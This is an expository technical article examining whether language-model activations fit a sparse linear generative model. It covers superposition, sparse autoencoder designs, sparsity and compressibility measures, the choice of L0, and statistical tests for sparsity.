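# Testing whether neural activations follow a sparse linear generative model

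## What the sparse linear model claims about activations

Each layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers, called an activation, from the previous layer's list. A language model, which predicts the next word or word fragment of a text, computes one activation per layer for each position in the text. An activation is a vector x with d dimensions, where d is often in the thousands, and people can't tell what it represents just by looking at the numbers.

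The sparse linear model is the hypothesis that a network has a large, fixed set of directions in activation space, each representing one property of the input, and that every activation is a sum of a few of those directions plus a little noise. Sparse autoencoders, the standard tool for breaking activations into interpretable parts, rely on this hypothesis. Whether real activations have this form is an empirical question that is harder to answer than it looks.

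### From neurons to directions

Each entry of x is the activation of one neuron, and some neurons represent a single thing. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give the example of neurons in image classifiers that respond to curves, but they add that neurons with a single meaning seem rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. The linear representation hypothesis therefore assigns meanings to directions rather than to individual neurons. Its best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for words. The vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen", as if gender were a direction.

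Activations can also have more feature directions than neurons. A space of d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions, but it has far more that are almost perpendicular. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it makes some of the features' directions overlap.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can lead a network to store more features than it has dimensions. They generated artificial inputs with known features, each of which was zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A small network compressed the feature values into fewer dimensions with a matrix W, then tried to recover them by applying the transpose of W, adding a bias and setting negative results to zero with a rectified linear unit (ReLU). With five features, two dimensions and every feature always active, the network kept the two most important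 features at right angles and dropped the other three. With twenty features and five dimensions, the network stored extra features along overlapping directions as sparsity rose, first in opposite pairs and later in more crowded arrangements. It never did this without the ReLU. Overlap does harm only when two overlapping features are active together, which is rare when features are sparse.

The experimenters built the sparse features into that experiment, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons don't prove that features overlap either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with two neurons. If two features lie along the two neuron axes and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular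 and so don't overlap.

### Six claims in one equation

In symbols, the model is

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ + ε

The f's are feature directions of length one. Together they form the dictionary, and their number m is usually much larger than d. The coefficients a give the strength of each feature on a given input, and nearly all of them are zero. The term ε is noise. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) treats linearity and sparsity as two hypotheses and requires the coefficients to be nonnegative. Dividing the model further is useful because at least six parts of the equation can fail while others hold.

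One part of the model is additivity, meaning that the contributions of different features add up and that a feature present more strongly contributes a longer vector in the same direction. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), calls these properties composition as addition and intensity as scaling, and considers them the deeper part of the hypothesis. He also noted that the 2022 definition had mixed them up with a separate claim, that every feature is one-dimensional. For example, the day of the week might occupy a plane instead of a single direction, and its contribution would still add to those of other features. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) accordingly replaces each direction with a small subspace and each coefficient with a set of coordinates.

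The dictionary also has to be the same for every input. If the direction for a property changed with the topic of the text, each activation might still be a sum of a few vectors, but no single list of m vectors would work for all activations. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) also require that no two directions overlap by more than a small amount.

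Deng and colleagues require the number of active features, k, to be far below the activation's dimension, d, whereas Mencattini and colleagues require only that it be far below the total number of features, m. Suppose d = 1,000 and m = 100,000. An activation with 2,000 active features is sparse by the looser standard, but any 1,000 linearly independent directions are enough to express every vector exactly, so the claim rules out no activations. Sparsity is informative only when k is small compared with d. It also requires the other coefficients to be zero, so a heavy-tailed pattern with a few large coefficients and many small ones does not qualify.

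Mencattini and colleagues leave independence of the coefficients out of the hypothesis, but find that the assumption is implicit in the training of sparse autoencoders. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the argument for text. Training minimises a squared error plus a penalty on active features. Up to constants, the squared error is the negative logarithm of a Gaussian likelihood and the penalty is the negative logarithm of a prior probability for the coefficients, so minimising their sum means looking for the most probable coefficients under that prior. The penalty is a sum over positions in the text, so the prior is a product over positions. Under such a prior, the features active at one word carry no information about those active at the next, and the expected number of active features is the same at the end of a long document as at its start. If the penalty is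 the sum of absolute coefficients, the prior is also a product over features.

Finally, the noise should be small and unstructured. A structured remainder of 5 percent would be stronger evidence against the model than a somewhat larger unstructured one.

This leaves open how many of a network's features must obey the equation. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) distinguishes a weak claim, that some or many features are linear directions, from a strong claim, that all or nearly all are. Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, considers the weak claim well supported and the strong one probably untrue. Each newly found direction supports the weak claim but provides little evidence for the strong one. However, the equation describes all of x, so anything the network represents in another format has to go into ε. A good fit therefore requires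 something close to the strong claim.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that runs the equation backwards, from x to the coefficients. It has one hidden layer, whose units researchers call latents. In the basic design, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, an activation passes through three steps, and a loss function governs the training:

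1. The encoder subtracts a learned offset from x, multiplies the result by a matrix and adds a bias. This gives one number per latent, the pre-activation.
2. The activation rule, here a ReLU, sets negative pre-activations to zero. What remains is the sparse code z.
3. The decoder multiplies z by a second matrix and adds the offset back, which gives the reconstruction x̂. The columns of this matrix are the SAE's estimates of the feature directions.
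4. The loss is ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute values in z. A larger λ produces a sparser code and a worse reconstruction.

The penalty also falls when active latents shrink, so the trained SAE underestimates how strongly features are present. Gao and colleagues avoid this with the TopK rule, which keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. They trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

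*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) instead uses JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold. A latent's pre-activation can be high when its feature is present and low, but sometimes still above zero, when the feature is absent. A plain ReLU lets these small positive values through. Lowering the bias would remove them, but it would also reduce the activation when the feature is present. JumpReLU sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged, and its training directly penalises the number of active latents. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) provides JumpReLU SAEs for all layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

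L0 measures an SAE's sparsity as the average number of active latents per activation. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures its reconstruction error as the squared error divided by the squared error from always guessing the mean activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than guessing the mean. The residual is x − x̂, the activation minus its reconstruction.

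An SAE also only approximates the search that classical sparse coding runs separately for each x to find the best code. Its encoder computes a code in one pass and can miss a better one.

### Three directions in a plane

A two-dimensional example from Shi and colleagues shows where the readout goes wrong. It uses three directions of length one, 120 degrees apart: f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−½, √3/2) and f₃ = (−½, −√3/2). The inner product of any two is −½, and the three sum to zero. The readout takes the inner product of x with each direction and applies a ReLU.

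If only the first feature is active, with strength t, then x = t·f₁ and its inner products with the three feature directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so the readout is exact even though there are three features in two dimensions.

If the first two features are active with strength 1, their sum is x = (½, √3/2), and the inner products are ½, ½ and −1. The readout has the right features active, but at half their true strengths. Doubling the encoder weights would correct the strengths here but make them too large in the previous case. With strengths 3 and 1, the inner products are 2½, −½ and −2, and the second feature is missing from the readout.

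A decoder that looks for the sparsest code can still choose the wrong one. Because the directions sum to zero, adding the same number c to all three coefficients leaves x unchanged, so (1, 1, 0), (2, 2, 1) and (0, 0, −1) all describe the same vector. If negative coefficients are allowed, the sparsest code is (0, 0, −1), not the true code (1, 1, 0). Banning negative coefficients makes the true code the sparsest again, but only for this dictionary. If the dictionary also has a fourth direction along f₁ + f₂, one active feature explains x perfectly. x alone does not determine whether one feature was present or two, so the evidence has to come from many activations, for instance from inputs on which f₁ occurs without f₂.

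This crowding eases in higher dimensions. The largest overlap between any two directions in a set must be at least the Welch bound, which is ½ for three directions in a plane and about 0.03 for 16,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions. Even so, a linear readout may still fail to recover features that are stored linearly. Shi and colleagues put two features in a single dimension, x = a₁ − a₂, where each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The best linear readout explains half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, while a ReLU readout explains 99 percent when p is 0.01. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) makes the same distinction between linear representation and linear accessibility. A poor score from a linear readout therefore does not show that a feature is absent.

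### A sparse code for any data

Every point in the plane lies between two neighbouring directions of the three, so a combination of at most two of them with nonnegative coefficients reproduces it exactly. Random noise would therefore get an L0 of at most 2 and an FVU of 0, even though no features generated it.

That example is extreme because k equals d, but the problem remains when k is smaller. An SAE returns a sparse code for any vectors it receives. With the TopK rule, the researcher sets the L0, so a low value is not a finding. A low FVU is more informative, but it can also result from capacity alone. Gao and colleagues observe that reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches d. At the other extreme, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per activation could reconstruct everything by spreading its latents densely through the space, but this would reveal no structure.

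Smith worries about a less extreme version. He imagines a network that represents coloured shapes with three colour directions and three shape directions. A large SAE might learn nine latents, one for each combination, instead of the six true directions. The wrong dictionary would look better by the usual measures, because it needs only one active latent per input instead of two.

The result also depends on the SAE's activation rule. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that each rule suits a different arrangement of concepts. ReLU and JumpReLU suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from the rest, while TopK suits concepts that differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions. In the paper's experiments, SAEs failed to recover concepts that did not meet these conditions.

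A trained SAE is not evidence that sparse features generated the activations, even if it scores well. Interpreting its scores involves four separate questions, which can have different answers.

- *Is the distribution of activations sparse in some dictionary?* This is a fact about the network and its inputs, and it holds or fails whether or not anyone trains an SAE. Klindt, O’Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, rely on compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, for guarantees that one can disentangle features. Those guarantees assume sparsity and cannot establish it.
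- *Does the SAE find that dictionary?* In the example of the coloured shapes it does not, although the data are perfectly sparse. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* blames the one-pass encoder for the failures of SAEs on unfamiliar kinds of input and regards superposition as unharmed. If that is right, a failing SAE is no refutation of the sparse linear model, just as a successful one is no proof.
- *Does the network use it?* A direction can account for much of the variance in x and have no effect on the output. Only an intervention, such as removing the direction and running the rest of the network, can tell. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, and they place recovering a direction and showing its causal role on separate ones.
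- *Do people understand it?* Smith's example is a variable that counts the passes through some internal loop. It could have its own direction, and the computation could depend on it, yet a person looking at the texts on which it is active might see no pattern in them.

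## Sparse and compressible signals

Activations could be sparse in either of two senses. In exactly sparse data, only a few coefficients are nonzero. In compressible data, every coefficient may be nonzero, but a few are so much larger than the rest that they alone nearly reconstruct the signal. An SAE can reconstruct either kind well. People usually read an SAE's active latents as a definite list of the features active in each input, but only exactly sparse data have such a list.

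### Counting the coefficients that matter

Let a be the vector of an activation's m coefficients. The strict measure of its sparsity is ‖a‖₀, the number of nonzero entries, and a is k-sparse if this number is at most k. The count is unstable because every nonzero entry adds one to it, however small the entry is. If 20 coefficients out of a million are large and the rest are a billionth of their size, ‖a‖₀ is one million.

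Lopes (2012), in *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing*, proposes a ratio instead:

s(a) = ‖a‖₁² / ‖a‖₂²

The ratio s is the square of the sum of absolute values divided by the sum of squares. If k entries are equal in size and the rest are zero, s is exactly k. For the vector (3, 1), s is 16/10 = 1.6, so the smaller entry counts as a little over half an entry. Rescaling all the coefficients leaves s unchanged, and s never exceeds the number of nonzero entries. *Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing* (Lopes, 2015) derives s from a family of entropy measures that ecologists use to count the effective number of species in a community. A parameter sets how much the small coefficients matter, and at one end of its range the measure is the plain count ‖a‖₀. Gao and colleagues applied the same ratio to the effects of SAE latents on a language model's output. Removing one latent affected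 an effective 10 to 14 percent of the output scores, while removing one coordinate of the activation affected an effective 60 percent.

*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) tested fifteen measures against six requirements, four of them from the economics of inequality. A measure must fall when magnitude moves from a large coefficient to a small one, or when the same amount is added to every coefficient. It must stay the same when the list is rescaled or duplicated. It must rise when one coefficient becomes very large, or when zeros are added. Only the Gini index, the usual measure of income inequality, met all six. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) reports that the pq-mean also met all six in the 2009 version of the comparison. The Gini index is computed by sorting the coefficients from smallest to largest and plotting the cumulative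 share of the total magnitude. The index is twice the area between this curve and the diagonal. It is 0 if all coefficients are equal and close to 1 if one coefficient holds all the magnitude.

The requirement about zeros makes the Gini index awkward for dictionaries. If k of the m coefficients are active with equal strength, the index is 1 − k/m, so adding latents that never activate raises it. The earlier example, with 2,000 of 100,000 features active in a space of d = 1,000 dimensions, has a Gini index of 0.98 although it isn't sparse in any informative sense. The ratio s is 2,000, which can be compared directly with d.

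### The error that remains after k terms

A single number can't describe how quickly the coefficients fall off. The best k-term approximation error does so for each k:

σₖ(a)_q = the smallest value of ‖a − b‖_q over all k-sparse vectors b

The best b keeps the k largest coefficients of a and sets the rest to zero. Dividing the error by ‖a‖_q gives the relative error. With q = 2, the squared relative error is the share of a's energy (its sum of squares) that the approximation misses. This share resembles the FVU of an SAE. *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics* (Gribonval, Cevher and Davies, 2011) calls a vector compressible if its relative error is far below 1 for some k much smaller than m.

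An older definition uses the weak ℓ_r ball of radius R, which contains every vector whose nth largest coefficient is at most R·n^(−1/r). This is power-law decay, and it is faster for smaller r. For r = 1, the nth largest coefficient is at most R/n, and the squared error after k terms is at most R²/k. Because this bound is absolute, a flat vector can satisfy it by being small, as Gribonval and colleagues point out. For example, a vector of a thousand coefficients, each 1/1000, lies inside the ball with r = 1 and R = 1, yet its ten largest coefficients hold only 1 percent of the energy. *Finite sample posterior concentration in high-dimensional regression* (Strawn, Armagan and colleagues, 2012) also uses an absolute bound, since its "(S, R)-compressible" vectors have an S-term error of at most R. Using relative error instead prevents a flat vector from qualifying just because it is small.

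### Which distributions produce compressible vectors

Suppose someone draws m coefficients independently from one probability density and keeps the largest fraction κ of them. As m grows, the relative error, raised to the power q, settles at a fixed value, for which Gribonval and colleagues give a formula:

G_q(κ) = ∫₀^τ t^q p(t) dt / ∫₀^∞ t^q p(t) dt

Here p is the density of the coefficients' absolute values, and τ is the threshold that a fraction κ of them exceed. For q = 2, G is the share of the energy in coefficients below the threshold.

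The Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall off exponentially, is the standard example of a density that people associate with sparsity. Its absolute values have density e^(−t), and a fraction e^(−τ) of them exceed τ, so τ = ln(1/κ). The energy below the threshold is 2 − (2 + 2τ + τ²)e^(−τ), and the total is 2. Dividing and substituting for τ gives

G₂(κ) = 1 − κ(1 + ln(1/κ) + ½ ln²(1/κ))

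For κ = 0.1 the bracket is 1 + 2.30 + 2.65 = 5.95, so the largest 10 percent of the coefficients leave about 40 percent of the energy unexplained. The largest 1 percent leave about 84 percent unexplained. So the Laplace distribution does not produce compressible vectors, despite its peak at zero. The table compares it with three other cases using the same calculation.

| Coefficients | Energy left after keeping 10% | Energy left after keeping 1% | s as a share of m | Gini index |
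|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 56% | 92% | 64% | 0.41 |
| Laplace | 40% | 84% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Heavy-tailed, density proportional to (1 + \|t\|)⁻⁴ | 15% | 48% | 25% | 0.60 |
| Exactly sparse, 1% nonzero and equal | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0.99 |

Gribonval and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb that needs only the average values of X² and X⁴, where X is a coefficient.

- If the average of X² is infinite, the distribution is compressible. A few huge coefficients dominate the sum of squares, and G₂(κ) is zero for every κ above zero.
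- If the average of X⁴ is finite, the distribution is not compressible. This covers the Gaussian, the Laplace and every other generalised Gaussian, a density proportional to exp(−|t|^c), however sharp its peak.
- If X² has a finite average and X⁴ an infinite one, the answer depends on the rest of the density. The heavy-tailed density in the table is somewhat compressible. The density 2|t|/(t² + 1)³, which has very little probability near zero, is not.

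"Not compressible" has a narrow meaning here, because the rule excludes distributions that produce exact zeros and describes only what happens as κ becomes very small. Suppose 99 percent of coefficients come from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.001 and 1 percent from one with standard deviation 1. The average of X⁴ is finite, so the mixture is not compressible under the rule, but the largest 1 percent of coefficients hold nearly all the energy. For a practical choice of k, G₂ at that k is more useful than the rule.

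### An ℓ1 penalty is not a Laplace model of the data

The basic SAE's penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients, their ℓ1 norm, corresponds to a Laplace prior, but Gribonval and colleagues show that Laplace-distributed coefficients are not the reason the method works.

Their argument is about compressed sensing, where m coefficients must be recovered from only d weighted sums of them, as in the sparse linear model. They assume random weights and no noise, and compare two ways of recovering coefficients drawn from a Laplace distribution.

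Least squares chooses the coefficient vector with the smallest sum of squares among all those that agree with the measurements. It does not use sparsity, and its expected relative squared error is 1 − d/m for any vector. The alternative is an oracle, a hypothetical sparse method that is given the positions of the k largest coefficients and estimates only their values. Its error is G₂(k/m) / (1 − k/d). A larger k leaves out less energy, but the estimates become less stable as k approaches d.

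With d/m = 0.1, least squares has an error of 0.90, while the oracle's error is about 0.93 even with the best choice of k. Least squares has the lower error whenever d/m is below about 0.15. A real ℓ1 method also has to find the positions, and in simulations with 256 Laplace coefficients it beat least squares only when d/m was above about 0.65. Even the oracle's error falls to 10 percent only when d/m is above 0.7. A dictionary of 100,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions has a ratio of 0.01, so if feature coefficients were independent Laplace variables, any sparse method would be unlikely to recover them.

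The general guarantees for ℓ1 recovery don't help either. They bound the error by a constant times the best k-term error, measured in the ℓ1 norm. The constant is at least 2, and it is finite only if k/m is below about 0.18. Even at k/m = 0.18, a Laplace vector has a relative k-term error of 0.51, so the bound is no smaller than the error from guessing zero for every coefficient.

Least squares can beat an L1 penalty on coefficients drawn from a Laplace distribution, even though the L1 penalty corresponds to a Laplace prior and least squares to a Gaussian one. This is possible because the most probable vector under a prior can be very different from a typical draw. Under a Laplace prior, the most probable coefficients often include many exact zeros, whereas a random draw has none. The L1 penalty produces these zeros because the absolute value function has a corner at zero. The penalty works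 well when the true coefficients are compressible.

Strawn and colleagues describe the ℓ1 penalty as a substitute for searching every possible set of k positions, which would take too much computation. They add that its worst-case performance is close to the best possible when most coefficients are exactly zero, whatever the distribution of the rest. Training an SAE with an ℓ1 penalty therefore doesn't require assuming that the coefficients follow a Laplace distribution, and a good reconstruction isn't evidence that they do.

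### A good histogram fit can mislead

Compressibility depends on the largest coefficients, which are a small part of any histogram. Gribonval and colleagues illustrate this with photographs from the Berkeley image database. They sampled 100 patches, ranging from 8 × 8 to 256 × 256 pixels, and expressed them in two standard bases, wavelets (small localised patterns at several scales) and cosine waves. Then they sorted the coefficients by size and averaged the sorted lists.

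A generalised Gaussian with exponent 0.7, fitted to the histogram of wavelet coefficients from 8 × 8 pixel patches, described those coefficients well. On larger patches it still matched the small coefficients, which make up most of the histogram, but it did not match the large ones in the sorted lists. Two heavy-tailed distributions matched the sorted lists much better. Their densities fall off roughly as t^(−2.67), slowly enough that the average of X² is infinite. By the moment rule, images are compressible if their coefficients follow either of these distributions, but incompressible if they follow the generalised Gaussian.

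This doesn't prove that images are compressible. The researchers tuned the heavy-tailed fits by hand, and they note that the coefficients of neighbouring wavelets are correlated, so the assumption of independent draws fails. The average of X² is also finite for any finite set of images, so the conclusion relies on extrapolating the tail to ever higher resolutions. The warning about histograms still applies to activations. Even when a histogram of coefficients has a tall peak at zero and a good parametric fit, you can tell little from it about how much energy the top k coefficients hold, whereas a plot of the sorted magnitudes shows this directly.

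### Error against k

In a known basis, exactly sparse and compressible data give different curves of error against k. If every activation has exactly 50 active features of similar strength, the error falls steeply until k = 50 and then stays flat, at zero or at the noise level. If the sorted coefficients follow a power law, the curve has no such corner. For example, if the nth coefficient is 1/n, the squared error after k terms is roughly proportional to 1/k, so doubling k halves it whether k is 10 or 1,000. The ratio s doesn't give a natural choice of k either, because it depends on the number of coefficients. For coefficients of 1/n, s is about 16 with 100 coefficients and about 89 with 100,000.

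The curves for SAEs on language models look smooth. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of TopK SAEs on GPT-4 activations as a function of k and the number of latents. With one million latents, the formula gives an FVU of about 0.36 at k = 32, 0.31 at k = 64 and 0.28 at k = 128. Each doubling of k reduces the error by 11 or 12 percent. They apply the formula only where k is well below d.

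Compressible activations would produce a smooth curve like this, but the curve doesn't rule out exact sparsity. The number of active features can vary between activations, and averaging over them then smooths out the corner that exact sparsity would produce. The formula is also smooth by construction, so it couldn't show a corner. More importantly, each point comes from a separately trained SAE with its own dictionary.

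*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows how much the retraining matters. The paper used data generated from 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with correlations between the features and an average of 11 active at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the true directions, also limited to 5 active latents, had an error of 4.88. The trained SAE did better by mixing correlated features into the same latent, so that one latent could stand in for several. The paper also proves that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. Retraining therefore lowers the left side of the curve and removes some of the steep fall that would reveal the true k.

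One could instead train a single SAE and vary k afterwards. When Gao and colleagues did this, the error kept falling slightly as k rose past its training value, then grew substantially. They interpret the turning point as overfitting to the training value rather than as a preferred k. The effect disappeared when they added a second loss term for the error with four times as many active latents.

*Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) ranks latents by their mean squared activation over many inputs. In the middle of the ranking, the values approximately follow a power law with exponents between −1.03 and −1.27, and they fall faster at the end. This curve differs from the sorted coefficients of a single activation, because a latent that is active on one input in 100,000 ranks near the bottom even if it has the largest coefficient on that input. Exactly sparse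 data could produce a curve of the same shape if its features differ widely in frequency.

### Choosing L0

If activations are exactly sparse, L0 has a correct value, and the experiment with 50 features shows that setting L0 below it damages the whole dictionary. If activations are only compressible, no value of L0 is correct. L0 is then a tolerance, like the quality setting of a compressed photograph, and raising it keeps weaker coefficients. Researchers often treat L0 as a tolerance when they compare SAEs by plotting error against L0, but they assume it has a correct value when they interpret the active latents as the features present in a text.

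Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for that value by measuring the average overlap between pairs of decoder directions, because latents that mix the same features should point in similar directions. In the synthetic data, the overlap was lowest at the true L0 of 11. They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. In both, the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. An L0 near 200 also gave the best results when they used a few latents to predict labelled properties of the text. These results are good evidence that the many public SAEs with an L0 below 100 are too sparse.

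The Gemma results are weaker evidence that a true k exists. In one layer, the overlap stayed low over a wide range of L0. In a second layer, it was lowest near an L0 of 200 with one activation rule and between 250 and 300 with a different one. The researchers suspected that an L0 of 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. They recommend the overlap measure mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly wrong.

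A better test might be to vary the penalty strength and check whether L0 plateaus. In their synthetic data, a wide range of penalty strengths with the JumpReLU rule all led to an L0 near the true value of 11. Power-law coefficients should produce no such plateau, because each reduction in the penalty would let in more of them.

### What the theorems take for granted

The results on compressible distributions assume a known basis in which the coefficients are independent draws from one distribution. A learned overcomplete dictionary is not a basis, and its coefficients are not guaranteed to be independent or identically distributed.

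When directions overlap, the energy of the coefficients no longer generally equals the energy of the activation. For the three directions in a plane that are 120 degrees apart, the coefficients (1, 1, 1) have an energy of 3, but the weighted directions sum to the zero vector. A different set of k directions may also approximate the activation better than the k with the largest coefficients. The coefficients of an SAE already reflect a choice of sparsity. Lopes warns that estimating sparsity by counting the nonzero entries of a solution is circular if the method that produced it assumed a sparsity level. The L0 of a TopK SAE is an extreme case because the choice of k determines it.

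Lopes's method estimates s without assuming sparsity, from random weighted sums of the coefficients. It doesn't work on activations, because the network's weights fix the d sums that an activation provides. Lopes proves that for any fixed set of measurements with fewer measurements than coefficients, every estimator has a large worst-case relative error. The error may be smaller for real coefficients, but showing that requires further assumptions about them.

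Features also differ in strength, and this alone can make a vector compressible. Suppose the coefficients are independent Gaussians and the nth has a standard deviation of 1/n. None has a heavy tail or is likely to be exactly zero, but the first ten hold about 94 percent of the energy on average, however many coefficients there are. Activations whose variance is concentrated in a few directions would also pass a test of compressibility, even if they contained no sparse features.

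Theorems about learning a dictionary from data require even stronger conditions. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that they guarantee recovery of the true dictionary, up to the order and scale of its directions, if the codes are exactly sparse and the sets of active features are well spread. Features in a neural network tend to occur together, which violates the second condition even if the first holds.

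## What data can decide when the dictionary is unknown

Theorems about learning a dictionary assume that the data are sparse in some dictionary. A test has to check that assumption, which is difficult because the sparse linear model does not specify the dictionary. To refute the assumption, a researcher has to rule out every possible set of m directions, and for some values of m and k, no data could do that.

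### When the claim is empty

*Testing Sparsity over Known and Unknown Bases* (Barman, Bhattacharyya and Ghoshal, 2016) points out two cases in which any set of activations satisfies the claim. If the number of activations, p, is at most m, each activation can be its own dictionary direction and so have exactly one active feature. If k is at least d, the claim rules out no vectors, as explained earlier. Data can therefore contradict the claim only when p is larger than m and k is smaller than d.

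SAE training usually meets the first condition easily. For example, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 512 million activations. The problem can remain for rare latents, though. If a latent is active on only one training input, its direction can copy whatever the other latents left unexplained on that input.

### A test that rejects very little

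Barman and colleagues also constructed a test for the case between these extremes. It assumes that the unknown dictionary has the restricted isometry property. If F is the matrix with the feature directions as columns, this means that every k-sparse coefficient vector a satisfies

(1 − ε)‖a‖ ≤ ‖Fa‖ ≤ (1 + ε)‖a‖

Combining a few directions then nearly preserves the length of the coefficient vector, so active features can't almost cancel each other.

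The test estimates the Gaussian width of a set of unit-length data vectors. To estimate it, one draws a random vector with independent standard normal entries, finds its largest inner product with any of the data vectors, and averages this maximum over many draws. Vectors confined to a small part of the sphere have a small width. The width is at most √d for the whole sphere and at most 2√(3k ln(m/k)) for the k-sparse unit vectors. Restricted isometry nearly preserves the width, so the width of activations with k-sparse codes can't be much larger than the second limit. The test accepts the data if the estimated width is at most twice that limit.

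Barman and colleagues prove two guarantees, each with a probability that the user can set close to 1. The test accepts data that have an exact k-sparse code (completeness) and rejects data that are far from having one (soundness). The soundness guarantee is weak because data may not count as "far" even if they need on the order of k/ε⁴ active features, additional coefficients of up to ε² on all the others, and an error vector with a length on the order of ε^(1/4). The theorem requires ε to be below 0.01. At ε = 0.01, k/ε⁴ is 100 million times k, and the error can be about a third of the activation's length, up to a constant.

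The theorem also requires (k/m)^(1/8) to be smaller than ε, so m must be more than 10¹⁶ times k. Realistic values of m are far too small. For example, (k/m)^(1/8) is 0.41 when k = 50 and m = 65,536. With these values and d = 2,304 (the width of Gemma-2-2b), the test would accept any data, because its threshold is about 131 and no set of unit vectors in 2,304 dimensions has a width above 48. Any set of a million unit vectors has a width of at most 5.3.

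Testing is much easier when the dictionary is known. For this case, Barman and colleagues give an efficient test that takes a single vector and rejects it if no code with on the order of k/ε² active features comes within ε of it. We can therefore feasibly check whether activations are sparse in one SAE's dictionary, but activations that fail could still be sparse in a different one. Barman and colleagues' result doesn't prove that testing with an unknown dictionary is hopeless, because they make no assumption about how the data arose, and a test that assumes something about the coefficients can do more.

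### Why fifty active features look Gaussian

If the coefficients are independent, sparsity should affect the shape of the distribution. The usual measure of this is excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of a centred variable divided by its squared variance, minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian and large for a variable that is usually near zero and occasionally far from it, such as the coefficient of a rare feature. A simple calculation shows that measuring the kurtosis of activations projected onto random directions fails to detect sparse features.

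The numbers below are back-of-the-envelope results, not published measurements. They assume that each of the m features is active independently with probability k/m, that an active coefficient is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that the feature directions are random. Let cᵢ be the inner product of feature direction fᵢ with the direction of projection. The variances of independent terms add up, and so do their fourth cumulants (the fourth moment minus three times the squared variance). For a rare feature, the variance and the fourth cumulant of the coefficient are both about k/m. This gives

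excess kurtosis ≈ (m/k) · Σcᵢ⁴ / (Σcᵢ²)²

- *Along a random direction*, the cᵢ behave like Gaussian numbers with variance 1/d. The sum of their squares is about m/d and the sum of their fourth powers about 3m/d², so the excess kurtosis is 3/k. For k = 50 it is 0.06.
- *Along a true feature direction*, one cᵢ equals 1 and the others are as before. The sum of squares is 1 + m/d = 29.4, and the sum of fourth powers is 1 + 3m/d² = 1.04. With m/k = 1,311, the excess kurtosis is 1,311 × 1.04 / 29.4² ≈ 1.6.

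The excess kurtosis of 0.06 along a random direction comes from variation in the number of active features, which has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about 7 under these assumptions. If exactly 50 features were active on every input, the excess kurtosis along a random direction would be approximately zero, while along a true feature it would still be about 1.5. Gaussian vectors also have an excess kurtosis of 0.06 in every direction if the square of their overall scale has a standard deviation equal to 14 percent of its mean, so the 0.06 isn't a sign of features.

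A researcher therefore has to search for the right directions, and kurtosis helps little until the search is close to one. At 60 degrees from a true feature, the excess kurtosis is only 0.16, and a random starting direction is typically about 85 degrees from the nearest of the 65,536 features.

The search can also find a high-kurtosis direction in pure noise. If we project n = 1 million isotropic Gaussian vectors in d = 2,304 dimensions onto the direction of any one of them, that vector lands about √d = 48 standard deviations from the centre. Its fourth power alone adds d²/n = 5.3 to the kurtosis, more than three times the excess of 1.6 for a true feature. Each data point can again serve as its own direction, even though there are far more points than dimensions. On fresh data, the false direction has an excess kurtosis of about zero while the true feature still has 1.6, so this kind of search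 needs held-out data.

Kurtosis is also insensitive to rare features. Under the same assumptions, a feature active on one input in 100,000 adds only about 0.02 to the kurtosis along its own direction. But when the feature is active, the projection lies almost 7 standard deviations from the background of other features, which would practically never happen by chance if that background were Gaussian. Counting extreme values is therefore more sensitive than computing kurtosis. All these figures depend on the assumptions. If active coefficients had Gaussian strengths, both 0.06 and 1.6 would triple. Correlations between features would invalidate the formula.

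### How well a sparse code can reconstruct noise

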